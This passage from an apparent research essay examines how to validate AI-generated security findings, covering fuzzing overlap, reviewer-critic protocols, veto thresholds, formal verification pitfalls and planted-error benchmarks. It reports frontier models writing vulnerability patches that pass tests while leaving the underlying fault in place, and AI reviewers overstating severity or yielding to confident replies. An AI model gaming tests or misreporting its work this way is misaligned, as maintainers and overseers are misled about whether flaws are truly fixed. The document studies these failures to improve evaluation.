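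A failed demonstration is harder to interpret. The OpenSSL test was decisive because it examined the exact step that the reviewers had got wrong. But a failure often means only that nobody has found the right input yet, as in the lcms2 case. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. One, a fuzzer, runs the engine on huge numbers of generated programs, and the other, an AI system, looks for flaws by reasoning about the code. In six months the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the AI system found 45, with a 25% overlap. Groß thinks 25% is too low, but separate experiments still put the overlap at only about 60%. A fuzzer's failure to trigger a candidate is therefore weak evidence against it.

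Passing a test can be misleading after a repair, too, because a test covers only the inputs someone chose to run. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often added code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

### What the rejection figures show

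Agarwal's pipeline rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79%. Agarwal calculated this afterwards by fitting all seven campaigns to the final list of stages, and no second person checked the fit. The lcms2 and wolfSSL campaigns give a cleaner figure because they used the settled protocol from the start. In those two campaigns, the pipeline rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%, though the small sample makes the 95% interval wide, at about 66% to 93%.

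A high rejection rate doesn't show that the pipeline rejects the right candidates. A pipeline that rejected four out of five at random would have almost the same rate, and the rate would also rise if the sessions hunting for flaws proposed worse candidates. What happened to the surviving candidates is better evidence. Maintainers merged many of the fixes, and several findings received official vulnerability numbers, although the status of two wolfSSL fixes is in dispute.

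There is no such evidence for the rejected candidates. If one in ten of the 135 was real, and all 36 survivors were too, the pipeline missed 27% of the real flaws. An operator could estimate this share by investigating a random sample of rejected candidates as thoroughly as the survivors. If all 30 in a sample were false, the share of real flaws among the rejected candidates would probably be below 10%.

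The figures also can't show how much the compulsory test contributed compared with the reviewers, because one expert ran every campaign and never left out a stage.

### Reviewers instructed to refute

Telling a reviewer to refute a finding gives it a reason to look for the weakest step in the argument, but also encourages it to reject real flaws. Agarwal's adversarial reviewers lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases where Agarwal measured their effect. Reviewers told to attack a finding might lower its score whether or not it was too high. Here they were probably right more often than not, because AI systems tend to overstate severity. CyberScoop reports that outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that Anthropic's Mythos model had rated high or critical. They confirmed over 90% as valid, but only about 62% as high or critical.

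In August 2026, Eric Qiu and Joyce Gill published *Adversarial Review*, the protocol with a main agent, a reviewer and a critic. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, and the main agent can change the code only after they agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all three roles.

The protocol did well when the goal was to write working code. On 105 programming tasks with hidden tests, the model solved 77% without any review, 75% with two separate reviewers, and 87% with a reviewer and critic. A design with three separate reviewers and a fourth session to combine their reviews solved 82%. The best two designs differ by only about five tasks. The reviewer and critic could send the code back several times and the two separate reviewers only once, so the extra revisions may explain part of the gain.

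On code review, the reviewer-critic protocol did worst of the four designs that Qiu and Gill compared. They gave each design 100 real code changes and measured how well its comments matched those of human reviewers. The protocol had an F1 score of 0.457, and the other three designs scored about 0.50. In one case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a genuine problem, but the critic gave in after the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. It is especially misleading because two sessions seem to have confirmed the same result.

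They then changed the instructions so that the critic had to choose one of three responses:

- It could agree with the review.
- It could disagree and cite code that contradicted one of the reviewer's points.
- It could raise a concern without such code. The reviewer then had to cite code that settled the matter, and keep or drop the point accordingly.

With this change, the F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of the four. Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same set of code changes, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. The new rule prevents a confident reply from overriding an objection. It would not have helped in the OpenSSL case, where all ten reviewers accepted the false step and there was no objection to protect.

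Criticism can also introduce mistakes. The protocol solved 75.2% of 500 real software issues, compared with 71.6% without review, but it processed about 4.5 times as much text. In one failure, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic didn't dismiss the question as irrelevant, so the main agent rewrote code that had nothing to do with the issue, and the repair failed its tests.

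### Letting a minority block a candidate

A majority vote is a poor filter when most judges approve nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had marked the feedback written by six of the feedback-generating models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

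A majority vote of all 14 rejected just 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, in which four rejections were enough to block an item. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The improvement is small. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid to begin with, and at these rates about 5.5% of what passed the veto would still be invalid. Choosing the threshold also took human-marked examples, so an operator can't simply reuse four.

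The panel rejects more real flaws when the threshold is lower. In the earlier example, each of ten blind reviewers endorses 90% of real flaws and 20% of false candidates, but 5% of the false candidates are so deceptive that each reviewer endorses them 95% of the time. The table shows the results for different thresholds, assuming that the reviewers err independently on real flaws.

| Rejections needed to block a candidate | Real flaws that pass | False candidates that pass |
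|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 74% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 93% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 5.0% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 6.3% |

If 40 of 200 candidates are real flaws, a threshold of three passes about 37 real flaws and 8 false ones. If a single rejection blocks a candidate, 14 real flaws and 5 false ones pass. The stricter rule spares maintainers three false reports but loses 23 real flaws, which is rarely a worthwhile trade. It would lose fewer if reviewers tended to reject the same real flaws. No threshold can block a false candidate that every reviewer endorses.

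Jain and colleagues also found a way to correct the judges' overall count. Let *g* be the true share of valid items, *a* the share of valid items that a judge accepts, and *r* the share of invalid items that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share *P* of all items, where

*P* = *g·a* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*), and so *g* = (*P* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1).

For example, if a judge with *a* = 0.96 and *r* = 0.25 accepts 92% of the items, only about 81% of all the items are valid. A one-point change in *P* moves this estimate by almost five points. Jain and colleagues made it more stable by fitting all 14 judges together, using human marks for the feedback from five models, and their largest error was 1.2 points. An operator could use this method to estimate roughly how many of a panel's endorsements are false, but not to identify which ones.

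### Flaws that cause no crash

Many flaws are hard to test for because nothing visibly goes wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs in which software breaks one of its own implicit rules, usually without a failure that automated tools would notice. To test for such a bug, someone first has to work out the rule.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes how the researchers got round this problem. They chose 21 bugs that developers had already fixed and gave Claude Mythos 5 the old code. The model had to produce an input that made the old and repaired versions behave differently. In some runs it also received the rule that the code broke. It used four methods:

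- In code review, it read the code and tested its ideas.
- In informal proofs, it argued in prose that the code was correct and looked for steps that failed.
- In symbolic execution, an engine used algebra to work out which inputs lead where.
- In fuzzing, a program tried large numbers of inputs.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
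| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Stating the rule nearly doubled what code review found, so a candidate should name the rule that the code supposedly breaks. A reviewer can then check separately whether the rule is right and whether the code breaks it. The symbolic execution result shows that compulsory tests can exclude real bugs. The model identified 13 real bugs by reading the code, but a pipeline that accepted only what the engine confirmed would have rejected 11 of them.

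An agent can also turn a rule about what code should do into a test. Anthropic describes an agent that infers such rules from the code's comments and function names, then writes tests that try many inputs. If it infers the wrong rule, correct code will fail the test and the agent will appear to have confirmed a false finding.

A formal proof, which a computer checks step by step, can cover every possible input. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In principle, a proof could show that an attacker can never tell good padding from bad, whereas the OpenSSL test covered only three cases.

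A computer can check a proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate into formal language the false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's translation required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. The paper also cites an agent whose formal statements passed the computer's basic checks 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification services, but the point holds regardless. A valid proof of the wrong statement has the same flaw as the wolfSSL demonstration, which correctly measured the wrong thing.

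### When there is nothing to run

Nobody can execute the C++ standard, so Agarwal's closest substitute for a test was to compare compilers, which implement it. Agents wrote 587 small test programs and ran them through several major compilers. Where the compilers disagreed, at least one might be wrong or the standard might be unclear, so someone had to reread the standard to decide. This led to three compiler bug reports. The method can't detect a misreading that all the compilers share. Such a misreading is quite possible, given how often separately written programs failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

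For the standard itself, Agarwal relied on the committee that maintains it, which accepted one report of a substantive defect and merged five editorial corrections. The committee's decision is an opinion, so it isn't an external check in the strict sense, but its members know what they meant the text to say and don't share a language model's training. Of about 23 candidates, Agarwal counts about 20 as confirmed, nearly all of them editorial. The pipeline caught four false reports of more serious defects. Agarwal says there were no other false reports, but any that the pipeline missed would show up only if the committee rejected them.

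### Planting errors to measure reviewers

If no test can settle a candidate, an operator can at least measure how reliable the panel is on cases with known answers. Zubeldia and colleagues did this with 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper and planted a total of 357 errors in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general argument. They also kept a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms.

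Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. On the clean copies, 30% of the leading systems' objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general objections. An operator could use such figures, broken down by reviewer and type of claim, to decide which endorsements to test first.

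To measure unanimous error in a review pipeline, testers can plant false candidates and record how often the whole panel endorses one. If a panel unanimously endorses none of 100 false candidates, the true rate could still be about 3%, which was enough in the earlier example to make a quarter of the unanimous endorsements false. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 false candidates with no unanimous endorsements. Invented candidates may also be too easy to reject. The most dangerous false candidates come from misunderstandings that the models share, so candidates that fooled earlier panels make better test material.

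An answer key also makes reviews easier to mark. Three models from different developers compared each review with the list of planted errors and decided which errors the review had caught. They were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, but that doesn't prove they were right, and a human checked their decisions on only one paper. There was no such list for objections to the clean copies, so judging those objections meant working out whether the paper itself was wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues ran calculations to check objections about the numbers and used computer algebra for the mathematics, but they left general objections and those about citations to panels of models.

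Old software can provide known errors to check findings against, so nobody has to plant any. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Anthropic's models found 316 further bugs in old versions of the programs they examined, of which 189 were already known or fixed. Each match with an existing fix confirms a finding without another review. The other 127 went to developers, since a finding can be correct even if no fix exists. However, some old bugs are in newer models' training data, which inflates their results. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem by using only papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, and an operator could likewise use only software fixes made after that date.
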